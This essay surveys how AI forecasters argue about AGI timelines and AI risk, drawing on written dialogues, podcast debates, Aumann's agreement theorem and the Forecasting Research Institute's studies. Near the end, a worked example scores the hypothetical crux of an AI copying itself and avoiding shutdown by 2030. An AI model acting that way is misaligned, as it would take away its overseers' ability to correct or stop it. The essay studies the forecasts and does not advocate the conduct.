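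But Christiano still couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky thought big jumps were common in technology, or that AGI would be unusual in having one. A few minutes earlier Yudkowsky had said he was "straight-up expecting AGI to be different", but he had also given examples of sudden changes elsewhere. A reader who found the series long and difficult recommended a shorter, clearer exchange between the two men in the comments on another post. Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually arranged a bet.

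### The 2023 dialogue

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, organised a much narrower discussion in 2023. *AI Timelines* is a three-hour live written dialogue in which Cotra, Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI) and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI discussed why their forecasts differed. Habryka asked them when AI could replace 99% of the fully remote jobs that existed at the time, and when humanity or its descendants would use 1,000 times as much energy. They had each drawn a probability distribution for both questions. For remote jobs, Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40.

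Everyone could therefore see the size of the disagreement before the discussion began. Habryka opened by asking Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil which of their own beliefs the other two would most dispute. He dealt with Cotra and Kokotajlo first, then brought in Erdil, and stopped twice to summarise. He also asked about assumptions that might have made their forecasts differ by accident, such as whether each forecast allowed for governments slowing AI down. Kokotajlo said he had assumed a delay of no more than a year. Cotra counted regulation among many things that might slow progress.

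Erdil's view turned out to be closer to Cotra's than their medians suggested. Cotra and Kokotajlo both based their forecasts mainly on computing power, as Cotra's 2020 report had. Erdil gave a 50% chance that this approach captured all or most of what mattered, and said that if he were sure of it he would more or less agree with Cotra. If it was wrong, he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected a much longer wait. Suppose he gave a 90% chance of arrival within 40 years in the first case and 10% in the second. Half of each adds up to 50%, which makes 40 years his median. (The 90% and 10% are only illustrative.)

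They also disagreed about Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take the law into account. Kokotajlo would add about three years to a forecast to allow for it, while the others were inclined to multiply. The choice hardly matters for a four-year forecast, which becomes seven years if you add three and eight if you double it, but a twenty-year forecast becomes 23 years or 40. Kokotajlo's reason was that people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps, but not when they extend a trend. For example, people don't halve the slope of a graph of computer speeds to allow for projects running late.

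The search for a crux was less successful between Cotra and Kokotajlo. Companies could still train much larger models by spending more on existing chips, but in a few years they would need to expand the whole supply chain. Cotra gave about a 25% chance that AI could replace the remote jobs before then, and Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not. They agreed about most of the obstacles but disagreed about how long each would take to overcome. Cotra remarked that the difference between 25% and 50% was "literally one bit of evidence", which is easy to find and hard to argue about. (Moving from odds of one to three to even odds takes about 1.6 bits, but her point still holds.) Habryka concluded that the disagreements they had found probably explained some, but not most, of the gap between the two.

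The most promising crux concerned transfer, the ability to use what one has learned in a very different situation. Erdil said he would probably shorten his timelines substantially if an AI trained on adventure games and other kinds of video game, but never on shooting games, became decent at a shooting game after about an hour's practice. Cotra would have shortened hers too. But this wasn't a double crux in CFAR's sense, because both doubted that AI would transfer so well within the next few years. They disagreed about whether AI needed such transfer to speed up AI development. Cotra thought that AI trained directly on programming and research could do it without such transfer, just as a grizzly bear can catch salmon without being generally clever. Kokotajlo agreed with her, and didn't consider transfer a crux for himself.

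### Six steps to superintelligence

Near the end, Kokotajlo wrote a short scenario in which superintelligence arrives in late 2026. He asked the others how likely they would consider AGI by 2027 after each stage:

| What has happened so far | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. A model better than GPT-4 can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2. A version trained as a general assistant becomes very popular | 65% | 37% | 12% |
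| 3. A bigger model plays some new games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. It keeps learning on the job, and millions treat it as a co-worker | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5. The next version does basically all the AI research at its company | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6. Superintelligent AGI exists | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Cotra's probability rose fairly steadily, because she found the whole story plausible and was mainly unsure how long each stage would take. Erdil's jumped at the fifth stage, which raised his odds of AGI by 2027 about 44-fold. No earlier stage raised them more than about 2.4-fold, and the first didn't change them.

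When asked about the jump, Erdil said he had imagined an AI doing nearly all the work of running an AI company. If it did only the research, he would raise his estimate slightly or perhaps not at all. By asking about one surprising figure, the participants found within a few messages that they had been using the same words for different things. Several also complained that the stages were ambiguous, and one warned that it would be hard to decide later whether each had happened.

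All three forecasters approved Habryka's final summary. Cotra and colleagues didn't report any change in their medians by the end of the session, but they listed observations that would change those medians.

### What made the difference?

The two projects differed in much more than how their moderators behaved:

| | 2021 conversations | 2023 dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Mainly the difficulty of alignment and the suddenness of AI progress | Dates for two events |
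| Preparation | Some earlier emails, but no shared agenda | Probability distributions for both questions |
| Definitions | Worked out during the argument | Milestones defined at the start, though the later scenario was vague |
| Length | Many hours over several sessions, plus long written follow-ups | Three hours |
| Result | Partial understanding, and summaries that needed repeated correction | A summary everyone approved, with some cruxes but no agreement on dates |

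The 2023 format looks better for timelines, but its participants had an easier task. They already shared much of their approach to forecasting, while Yudkowsky was trying to teach Ngo a different way of thinking about intelligence. Neither group repeated its discussion without a moderator, so we can't tell how much Soares or Habryka added. The clearest evidence that moderation helps comes from small episodes, such as the one about the genetic bottleneck, where Soares cleared up an already visible misunderstanding in one sentence.

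Similarly, the reasons the forecasters later gave for changing their minds were new evidence rather than arguments from the dialogue. Cotra and colleagues returned to it in the comments a little over a year later. Kokotajlo's median was still 2027. Erdil now expected remote jobs to be automated in about 30 years instead of 40, and said that AI companies' revenue had grown especially fast compared with what he had expected. Cotra had shortened her timelines substantially, mainly because AI had improved at tasks lasting a few hours almost twice as fast as she had predicted.

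The dialogue did make that evidence easier to interpret. Erdil had described a typical future in which AI might win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in five years and individual AI companies might earn $30 billion a year in ten years, and a reviewer could see that progress was running well ahead of that. The reviewer also thought Kokotajlo had been somewhat too aggressive about 2024. Kokotajlo replied that the six-stage scenario had been a thought experiment, not his median forecast, and that he should have made this clearer. He has since said that the world had roughly reached stage 4, some months late.

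Cotra and Kokotajlo also found a difference they had missed in the original three hours. Cotra had expected AI assistants that could book flights and do simple shopping by the end of 2024, and counted their absence as a reason for longer timelines. If those assistants had arrived as well, she said, her timelines would have matched Kokotajlo's. He hadn't expected useful assistants until a year or two before superintelligence, so their absence in 2024 hardly affected his view.

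Kokotajlo and others have run the scenario exercise several more times, and he reports that participants found it valuable. They got more out of having to write down their own median scenario than out of the discussion, so later sessions have consisted mostly of writing.

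## Does speaking live work better than writing?

People who talk live can clear up a simple misunderstanding in seconds, as the laboratory comparisons of speech and text would suggest. Recorded conversations about AI timelines contain several good examples. But in one conversation the speakers were still using a key word differently almost forty minutes after one of them had defined it, and the recordings show few signs of anyone changing an estimate on the spot. How well these conversations worked depended a lot on whether the speakers were trying to understand each other, win an argument or entertain a room.

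### Two colleagues compare forecasts

On 28 March 2025, Epoch AI released *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?*, a conversation of about four hours between two Epoch colleagues, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. Erdil had the longest timelines at Epoch, and Barnett thought his own might be the shortest.

Erdil and Barnett began by choosing to forecast when economic growth would exceed 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. Erdil's median was about 35 years away. He guessed that Barnett would say 15 or 20 years, and Barnett corrected this to 10 to 15.

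Barnett then pointed out that answers to a question Epoch often discusses, when growth will exceed 30% a year, can be misread. His median was 20 years or slightly more, but he was only 70–80% sure that AI as good as humans at everything would make the economy grow that fast. If we take 75% and assume that the growth would follow quickly, he was about two-thirds sure of having the AI by his median date for 30% growth (0.67 × 0.75 is about 0.5). Someone who heard only "20 years" would think he expected the AI later than he did.

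He also asked Erdil why, if every update shortened his timelines, he didn't "update all the way" and join Barnett. Erdil's timelines had shortened since the 2023 dialogue with Cotra and Kokotajlo, but he wasn't sure that he had updated often enough to show a bias. He said that before he knew much about AI, he might have put 30% growth 200 years away. Barnett had started with a date late in this century. Barnett suggested that they had reacted to the same news in the same way from different starting points, and Erdil thought this might be right. If so, going over the latest AI results together wouldn't bring their timelines much closer.

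They agreed that AI would change the economy mainly by doing ordinary work, and that people pay too much attention to the idea of AI as a brilliant scientist. Much of their disagreement was about agency, by which Erdil meant carrying out a plan competently and adapting it when circumstances change. He thought AI had improved far more slowly at this than at mathematics.

Erdil also had an evolutionary reason to expect agency to be hard for AI. Computers needed roughly a 100,000-fold improvement in hardware and software to get from the level of a middling club chess player to that of a world champion. Such a wide gap between people suggests that evolution did little to optimise chess ability. People differ much less at sprinting or handling objects, which evolution has been refining for a very long time. He therefore expected machines to have more trouble with abilities that nearly everyone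 has, though he admitted that there were counterexamples.

Erdil's example was Claude playing Pokémon. Claude needed about 72 hours to get out of one cave, even though its training data included many guides to the game. Barnett replied that Operator, an AI agent that uses a web browser, kept getting stuck in loops when he tried to get it to do routine tasks. He might not have mentioned this in a debate, since it supported Erdil's side.

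Barnett was still more optimistic. AI had mastered games, then language, then much of mathematics, so he thought only one or two big obstacles might remain. Erdil expected further obstacles to appear as AI solved the known ones. He also noted that the earlier successes had come with enormous growth in computing power, which can't continue at the same rate for long.

Neither seems to have changed his median during the conversation, but they did explain clearly where they differed. This was easier for them than for most opponents because, like the forecasters in the 2023 dialogue, they already shared a way of thinking about AI and the economy. Their timelines differed threefold, but a few weeks later they both helped to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work.

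### A debate with two moderators

Kokotajlo and Narayanan had much less in common when they met on the Limitless Podcast in June 2025. The hosts, Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, had seven topics to cover in about 70 minutes.

Some misunderstandings disappeared quickly. Narayanan disputed the idea that a million copies of an AI, each running at 50 times human speed, would make things go "a million times faster". Within a few seconds, Kokotajlo had said that his estimates never came close to a million, and Narayanan had apologised for misremembering.

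Narayanan and Kokotajlo also turned out to agree that the world in 2027 would look more or less like the world in 2025. Narayanan's prediction sounded like a disagreement until Kokotajlo said in his next turn that he thought so too. In *AI 2027*, AI improves very fast inside AI companies during 2027, but the new factories don't start going up until 2028. Two people writing essays could have spent months arguing over whether 2027 would look normal.

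They had much more trouble with "superintelligence":

| Minute | Speaker | What he said about it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Kokotajlo | It is better than the best humans at every important cognitive task, even if only slightly |
| 20 | Narayanan | If AI will be only slightly better at most tasks, how can it also be far beyond the best humans? |
| 33 | Narayanan | AI that slightly outperforms humans at most tasks isn't superintelligence |
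| 34 | Kokotajlo | The definition was all relevant tasks, including acting independently in the world |
| 51 | Narayanan | Most tasks are like writing, so even an "army" of superintelligences would bring only slight gains |

Part of this is a real disagreement. Narayanan thinks extra intelligence can't do much about the limits on performance in fields such as law and medicine, and Kokotajlo expects massive gains in many fields. But they were also discussing different systems. Narayanan kept returning to an AI that was a little better at most tasks, while Kokotajlo meant one that could also run a company or a factory by itself.

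At minute 33, Narayanan said that AI should be compared with people who use AI as a tool, rather than with people who have no technology. By that standard, an AI could beat every unaided expert and still not count as superintelligent. Nobody followed this up. A few minutes later, one of the hosts returned to his earlier comparison of AI to a demon in Pandora's box, and Narayanan had to work out what it meant in technical terms before he could answer.

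They also dropped a point, much as letter writers do. At minute 50, Kokotajlo said that Narayanan's position confused him and contradicted something Narayanan had said earlier. Narayanan replied that he didn't know what the contradiction was and moved on, and Kokotajlo never explained it. Kokotajlo may have been thinking of minute 25, when Narayanan said that "we've already lost" if people put AI in charge of factories and let it own wealth, whereas at minute 50 Narayanan sounded hopeful about a world that already had superintelligence. A moderator could have asked what the contradiction was, but neither host did.

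Speaking didn't keep their turns short, either. When Narayanan asked why slightly better AI would speed things up so much, Kokotajlo talked for about five minutes. Narayanan replied with three points, and Kokotajlo addressed them in reverse order for more than four minutes.

The most useful exchange took about a minute. Kokotajlo asked Narayanan to suppose that very powerful AI arrived by the end of 2027. Narayanan said he would then have been massively wrong about timelines, and that if research on controlling AI hadn't sped up as well, "we're in a bad place". Kokotajlo said he would feel much more optimistic if superintelligence were another 15 years away. By considering what each would think if the other were right, they found that much of their disagreement about safety depended on when they expected powerful AI to arrive.

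### Benson-Tilsen makes his case aloud

Benson-Tilsen debated AGI timelines aloud with Liron Shapira about four months after his written dialogue with Demski appeared. Shapira hosts the podcast *Doom Debates* and thinks AI is likely to cause human extinction. *Is AGI Really Decades Away?* (Shapira, 2025) gives the running time as 53 minutes and lists the minute when each topic began.

After three minutes, they were discussing the least impressive task that AI would be unable to do within two years. After six, they had a possible test, which was to prove Cantor's theorem "from scratch". The theorem states that any set, even an infinite one, has more subsets than members, which implies that some infinities are larger than others. The proof takes only a few lines, but finding it required an original idea.

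This was clearer than anything in the dialogue with Demski, since it named a task and a deadline. But the proof is in many textbooks, so an AI that writes it out has shown very little. The test's value depends on what "from scratch" rules out. A proper test would probably require training a capable model on text with all the related mathematics removed, which AI companies have little reason to do. Benson-Tilsen had run into the same problem in 2023, when a reader suggested testing an AI that had seen almost no human mathematics.

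The test doesn't seem to have settled much. Shapira and Benson-Tilsen spent nine minutes on whether AI models lack "a spark of creativity", the longest topic, and another seven on which of them was being overconfident. "Creative" and "confident" were two of the words that had caused the most trouble in writing. Shapira also had his own "black box" test for AGI. They then spent over eight of the last eleven minutes on whether progress on benchmarks would shorten Benson-Tilsen's timelines.

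The faster start may have had more to do with Shapira than with the live format, since he asked for clear goalposts almost at once. Benson-Tilsen had also already made some concrete predictions in writing, and he had plenty of practice by November 2025.

In *Rationalist Podcasts Unite!*, a July 2025 joint episode with another podcast, Shapira said that guests in his debates usually don't change their estimates at all. He called it his "greatest victory" when one guest raised his probability of AI catastrophe by five percentage points. He said that probably more than half of what he says in a debate restates the guest's position, to check that he has understood it. This takes "the whole two hours", so he often reaches his own counterargument just as the episode ends.

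That is only one host's impression, and private conversations may shift people's estimates more, as they did Demski's. But we can't tell whether any of those conversations made his estimate more accurate.

### Debating in front of an audience

A debate can fail to change either debater's mind and still be useful to the people watching. In the same episode, co-host Eneasz Brodski recalled that public debates about religion rarely changed anyone's mind during a conversation. His own beliefs had taken months to change. He still thought those debates had helped shift public opinion over the years, though he could not separate their effect from everything else that was happening.

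The Munk Debates, a Canadian series, try to measure a debate's effect on the audience by asking it to vote before and after. In Toronto in June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. The share of the audience that agreed with the motion fell from 67% before the debate to 64% afterwards. The side that gains votes wins, so LeCun and Mitchell won.

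A change of three points is weak evidence of what the audience learned. It could mean that 3% of voters changed their minds, or that 20% moved one way and 17% the other. A yes-or-no vote also doesn't record a shift from 90% sure to 60% sure. And the vote wasn't about timelines, since someone who expects dangerous AI in 2100 could support the motion.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, listed ways the two sides had talked past each other. One was that speakers moved from whether AI would ever be an existential threat to whether it would be one soon, or whether today's language models would lead to it. Sometimes they moved on to which policies to adopt, or whether other problems deserved more attention. They also differed over whether to count future efforts to make AI safe. Two people who agree that AI would be deadly if nobody did anything, and that engineers will probably prevent this,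 may still disagree about whether to call AI an existential threat.

The audience had more control at LessOnline, a conference in Berkeley, in June 2026. In *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity*, Shapira (2026) defended three claims against anyone who wanted to challenge him, with 15 minutes set aside for each claim. When half the audience raised flags, the next challenger replaced the current one.

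Shapira's first claim was "Godlike ASI is coming soon". The first challenger, Igor, argued that training such an AI might take more electricity than the world has. Shapira expected AI to become more efficient. Igor said he didn't expect godlike ASI until 2032, and Shapira replied that 2032 counted as soon. Igor had just begun to answer when the flags went up.

The third challenger was the first to ask what "godlike" and "soon" meant, more than five minutes into the round. Shapira said that soon could mean within ten years, but he would still call 2050 "pretty soon". He used "godlike" to mean as astonishing as our civilisation would be to someone from the year zero. The challenger wouldn't have used the word for that, and expected physical bottlenecks to prevent it within ten years, but was unsure about twenty. They ended "mostly in agreement". If "soon" can mean as late as 2050, many people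 with long timelines can agree with the claim as well as people with short ones.

The flags kept the session lively and let several people speak, but they made it hard to stay with one question. The round took about nine minutes in the published recording, with three challengers. The flags were also ambiguous. Shapira told the audience that some were probably objections to the direction of his answers, though the challenger was always the one who had to leave.

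### Meeting without an audience

At a conference, people can also argue in private. The Curve, first held in Berkeley in November 2024, brings together AI company staff, safety researchers, policy specialists and sceptics, many of whom know one another's views mainly from the internet. Much of its value probably comes from conversations between the talks and debates. Two people can discover over lunch that they mean different things by AGI, think about it overnight and talk again the next morning. This allows both quick correction and time to think, a combination that neither a podcast nor a written dialogue offers.

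The effect of speaking live is very hard to judge from outside. Lunchtime conversations leave no transcript, and people who travel to meet their opponents are probably easier to talk to than those who stay at home. Some members of the *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" camps wrote a joint article after their 2025 debates, but we don't know how much talking in person contributed.

### What the recordings leave out

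Published recordings are a biased sample of live conversations, because the participants agreed to talk, the conversation went well enough to release, and often a host thought people would enjoy it. We know about Benson-Tilsen and Demski's disappointing video call only because they went on to publish 20,000 words of dialogue. Most people whose call goes badly probably don't continue the discussion.

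The recordings also don't show what the same people would have achieved in writing. Erdil provides the closest comparison, since he wrote in the 2023 dialogue and spoke in 2025. He located the main disagreements well both times, but with different partners and more than a year of new evidence in between. Both conversations also had stated medians, a defined milestone and partners who wanted to know why they disagreed, none of which depends on speaking. To isolate the effect of speaking, someone would have to randomly assign pairs of forecasters to talk or write, then test how well each could state the other's view.

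One of the more obvious drawbacks of live talk is that nobody can check a calculation while listening to the next sentence. Kokotajlo said that AI research would go about 25 times faster once AI was slightly better than the best human researchers. He explained that the AIs would run at about 30 times human speed but would be short of computing power, and that his group had asked researchers how much a shortage would slow them down. He didn't say what the researchers had answered, so listeners couldn't reproduce the 25, and he referred them to an appendix on the website. When Igor's argument about electricity came to depend on how fast AI was becoming more efficient, he could only say, "We would have to see the specific numbers".

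An audience also puts pressure on people to perform. Shapira complained that most guests debate like pundits, making points and defending their egos without showing what would change their minds. He compared his own role to "camping" in a shooting game, where a player stays in one good spot and fires at whoever comes past. That approach may be entertaining, but it gives him little reason to explore the other person's views.

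The records are often poor as well. Demski's misremembered figure from an unrecorded talk was one example, but even a published transcript can mislead. Bankless' *Runaway Superintelligence or Normal Technology?* (2025), a second transcript of the Kokotajlo and Narayanan debate, swaps the two guests' names in the opening exchanges. A reader who trusted it would think Narayanan expected an economy run by superintelligences and Kokotajlo doubted that superintelligence made sense.

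In the Limitless Podcast debate, Kokotajlo probably was the one who asked Narayanan whether he doubted that superintelligence would come soon and, separately, that it would transform the economy quickly if it did. Narayanan agreed. This was perhaps the clearest summary of the disagreement in the debate. The transcript, which mostly names speakers correctly, attributes the question to Hoffman, but it comes at the end of a speech in which he says he still can't see where the two guests disagree.

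Few people have time for the full recordings. At 150 words a minute, Erdil and Barnett's four hours come to about 36,000 words, nearly twice the length of the Benson-Tilsen and Demski dialogue that readers found long. Many people will therefore rely on summaries. *Is AGI Just Around the Corner?* condenses Benson-Tilsen's debate with Shapira into four minutes. Its description presents Shapira as the sceptic and Benson-Tilsen as arguing for continuous gains in AI capabilities, which is close to the opposite of what Benson-Tilsen has argued in writing since 2023.

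## Would the two sides agree if they understood each other fully?

After four hours of conversation, Erdil and Barnett could explain where they differed, but their medians were still at least twenty years apart. Yet a well-known theorem implies that two honest, perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions can't keep disagreeing once they know each other's estimates. Real forecasters don't meet these conditions, but it helps to know which ones they fail. The Forecasting Research Institute came close to testing whether full understanding leads to agreement. It paid 22 people, in two groups, to spend two months working out why they disagreed about the dangers of AI. By the end they could mostly state each other's arguments, but the two groups were still far apart.

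### Aumann's theorem

In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that two people who meet certain conditions can't "agree to disagree". They have to be Bayesians, who attach a probability to everything that might be true and revise it by the laws of probability as they learn more. They need a common prior, meaning that they would have given the same probabilities before either learned anything. Their current estimates also have to be common knowledge, meaning that Ana knows Ben's estimate, Ben knows that she knows it, she knows that he knows that, and so on without end, and likewise for Ana's estimate. If all this holds, the two estimates must be equal, even if neither person knows what evidence the other has.

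The theorem doesn't cover how the estimates would become common knowledge. In 1982 John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis showed that talking is enough if there are only finitely many ways the world could be. Two such people can take turns announcing their estimates, revising them after each announcement, and they will eventually reach the same number.

For example, suppose Ana and Ben agree that the chance of AGI by 2031 depends on two secret experiments. Each experiment has a 50% chance of success, regardless of the other's result. The chance of AGI by 2031 is 100% if both succeed, 67% if only the first does, 33% if only the second does, and zero if both fail. Ana learns that the first experiment succeeded, and Ben learns that the second failed. Each knows which experiment the other has heard about, but not its result.

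| | Ana's estimate | Ben's estimate | What the listener works out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before they talk | 83% | 33% | |
| Ana announces 83% | 83% | 67% | The first experiment succeeded, or she would have said 17% |
| Ben announces 67% | 67% | 67% | The second experiment failed, or he would have said 100% |

They agree after two messages, without describing their evidence. They also don't meet in the middle, which would have been 58%.

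Someone can convey new information just by repeating an estimate. Suppose someone picks a whole number from 1 to 9 at random, and Ana and Ben want to know whether it is 3 or 4. Ana learns which of the groups 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9 contains the number. Ben learns which of the groups 1–4, 5–8 and 9 contains it. The number is 1, so Ana says the chance is one in three and Ben says it is one in two. Ana then says one in three again. If her group had been 4–6, Ben's answer would have told her that the number was 4, and she would have been certain. Because she repeated her estimate, Ben can rule out 4, and he changes his answer to one in three.

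Benson-Tilsen's estimate hardly moved in 20,000 words, and by this logic an ideal Demski would have treated that as evidence. An ideal Benson-Tilsen would have done the same with the fact that Demski's estimate stayed as high as 30%.

### How long would agreement take?

Many people who hear about the theorem suspect that the conversation would have to be absurdly long. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, started with the same suspicion and proved that it is mostly wrong. (The two secret experiments follow a formula of his.)

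Two people who meet Aumann's conditions need at most 1/(δε²) messages to bring their estimates within ε of each other with a probability of at least 1 − δ under their shared prior. To get within 25 percentage points with 75% probability, they need at most 1/(0.25 × 0.25²), or 64, messages, which would take about eleven minutes at ten seconds a message or about fifteen months at a week a message. To get within 10 points with 90% probability, they need at most 1,000 messages, which would take just under three hours or about nineteen years at the same rates.

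The proof takes the estimate a person would give in each possible state of the world, squares it, and averages the squares, weighted by how likely each state is. Someone who knows nothing gives the same estimate in every state. As people learn more, their estimates spread out towards 0 and 1, and this average rises. As long as the probability that the two disagree by more than ε is at least δ, each message raises the average by more than δε². The average can never exceed 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

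The limit on the number of messages is the same however much each person knows, whether they are beginners or experts with thousands of relevant facts. Aaronson shows that they don't have to send exact numbers either. They can say "high", "low" or "medium" compared with what an onlooker would expect, though the guaranteed limit is then considerably larger.

Working out what each message implies is much harder than sending it. Aaronson's method for people with limited computing ability needs so many steps that he calls it impractical. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) offers much faster procedures that don't assume any particular probability distribution. But even a fast agreement may be wrong, since two people who both ignored their evidence and said 50% would agree at once. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) treats as an open question when the agreed number will also be roughly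 correct.

### The trouble with a common prior

Aaronson points out that if two people met Aumann's conditions, someone who had just announced an estimate should expect the other's next estimate to equal it on average. Few people begin a debate about AI timelines with that expectation. Suppose Ana tells Ben that she gives AGI by 2031 a 40% chance. He might go higher or lower than 40%, depending on what else he knows, but under those conditions she shouldn't expect him to stay closer to his own 5%. In the secret experiments, when Ana announced 83%, she thought Ben was equally likely to move to 67% or 100%, which average 83%.

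One possible reason is that their estimates aren't common knowledge. Demski's estimate changed depending on whom he was with, and he misremembered what Benson-Tilsen counted as high confidence. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, which deals with groups whose members can each act alone, notes that people may struggle to make their honest estimates common knowledge. It also calls the assumption of identical priors problematic, and differing priors are probably the bigger obstacle to agreement on timelines.

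Suppose Ana and Ben have shared everything they know and agree that the evidence is four times as likely if AGI is coming by 2031 as if it isn't. Before seeing it, Ana gave AGI by 2031 a 14% chance, or odds of one to six, and Ben gave it 1.3%, or odds of one to 76. Multiplying both sets of odds by four gives 40% for Ana and 5% for Ben. They still differ by 35 percentage points, even though they understand each other fully and agree about what the evidence means.

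Erdil and Barnett may be a real example of this. They suspected that they had reacted to the same news in much the same way. If so, most of their disagreement was there from the start.

Some economists think differences like this should disappear on reflection. If Ana and Ben ask why their priors differ, they may find a cause, such as different teachers or friends. Before that cause took effect they had the same prior, so they should treat everything since then as evidence. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson take this argument back to conception, where any remaining difference between Ana and Ben would have to be in their genes. If Ana would have held Ben's opinion with different genes, she has little reason to prefer her own opinion.

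Aaronson rejects this. He argues that Sunday school lessons partly set five-year-olds' priors, rather than updating a shared prior over all possible religions. He also thinks Ana can work out what she would believe if she started from Ben's prior without being obliged to believe it. This seems right as a description of people, and someone who first learned about AI from friends who expected it soon may have acquired a prior in a similar way. But the argument from genes still has some force as advice, since Ana can hardly claim that her starting point is better because it is hers.

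So when two people go on disagreeing, at least one of Aumann's assumptions has failed, but the theorem doesn't show which. They might have different priors, be biased, or have failed to explain themselves. To find out whether better explanations would help, someone has to get opponents to explain themselves thoroughly, then measure how much disagreement is left.

### The 2022 persuasion tournament

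From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts on particular risks, forecast dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. The Institute and Rose Hadshar describe a four-stage process. Participants had incentives both to forecast accurately and to share persuasive arguments.

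*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in four months of discussion, neither experts nor superforecasters materially changed the other group's views. The median expert ended with a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster with 0.38%. The two groups often agreed about AI in the near term, and some of their differences there were modest. For example, experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters in 2035. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall, so accuracy gave neither group grounds to overrule the other.

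Readers suggested several reasons for the stalemate. The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that many participants had hardly met the arguments about AI extinction before, and might not be able to absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. One participant remembered the discussion tailing off. Another hadn't noticed anyone with much expertise in machine learning. The Institute designed its next study partly to test these explanations.

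### Two months of trying to find the disagreement

The new study, an adversarial collaboration that ran in April and May 2023, was much smaller and dealt only with AI. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited eleven "sceptical" participants, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited eleven "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers and general researchers who knew a lot about AI, whom they expected to put it above 10%. They chose people who seemed able to explain their views and work with opponents.

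All 22 forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This was defined as either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics also read a series of essays by Karnofsky on why this might be the most important century, and most attended three hour-long sessions where they could question experts on AI risk.

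Most of the discussion took place in writing on a private forum, where moderators started threads on the main disagreements and stepped in when people became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group. The pair summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, in effect combining the double crux method with an Ideological Turing Test. The researchers moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls. Over the eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

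| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001–2% | 2.4–55% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so as a group they didn't clearly move in either direction. The concerned group became less worried, with six members lowering their forecasts and none raising them. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than they had expected. GPT-4 had just come out, and many leading figures in AI signed a public warning during the study. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to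 a non-catastrophic AI takeover, and one gave no reason. After two months, every sceptic was still less worried than every member of the concerned group.

### Did they understand each other?

In a survey at the end, participants listed the three best arguments for each side. For the sceptical side, both groups wrote that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for AI risk rests mostly on theory. For the other side, both listed the speed of recent progress, the difficulty of controlling AI, and the incentives for companies to be careless. One sceptic, writing as an exasperated opponent, complained about the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness".

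Rosenberg and colleagues count this as moderate evidence that misunderstanding was not the main problem. That seems fair, but the survey was easier than a proper Ideological Turing Test. The researchers compared the lists themselves, and they didn't ask participants during the project whether the other side had understood them. Some participants volunteered that it hadn't. Seven of the eleven sceptics and six of the eleven concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group.

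The lists also differed in a way that a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed. The concerned group's own list began with the argument that avoiding extinction would require many things to go right, but the sceptics left this out when they summarised the concerned view. Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one person who made the argument, so the omission may not mean much. Still, the argument is the reverse of the sceptics' own, which is that extinction requires many things to go wrong. A sceptic who hasn't noticed that the concerned group sees survival as the unlikely chain of events can list all their other points correctly and still not understand why they are so worried.

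### Scoring a crux

The researchers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The researchers turned 33 of them into questions that participants spent ten minutes each forecasting, and asked four questions that participants spent about an hour each on. All but one of the questions would have an answer by 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was, and how likely an AI catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then used each participant's overall forecast of a catastrophe to work out how likely one would be if the event didn't happen.

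The question that could change someone's mind most may not be the best crux, because the answer that would change it may be very unlikely. If AI caused two incidents by 2030 that killed large and increasing numbers of people, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. But the median sceptic gave this only about a 0.2% chance, so finding out whether it happens will probably tell them very little. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore scored each question by its *value of information*, which measures how much the answer would reduce a person's uncertainty on average.

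For someone who gives a catastrophe the probability p, the uncertainty is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). This is zero when the person is certain either way and greatest at 50%. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe. The crux is whether AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Logarithms to base 10 give these figures:

| | How likely Alice thinks this is | Her chance of catastrophe | Her uncertainty |
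|---|---|---|---|
| Now | | 20% | 0.2173 |
| AI shows this behaviour by 2030 | 35% | 28% | 0.2575 |
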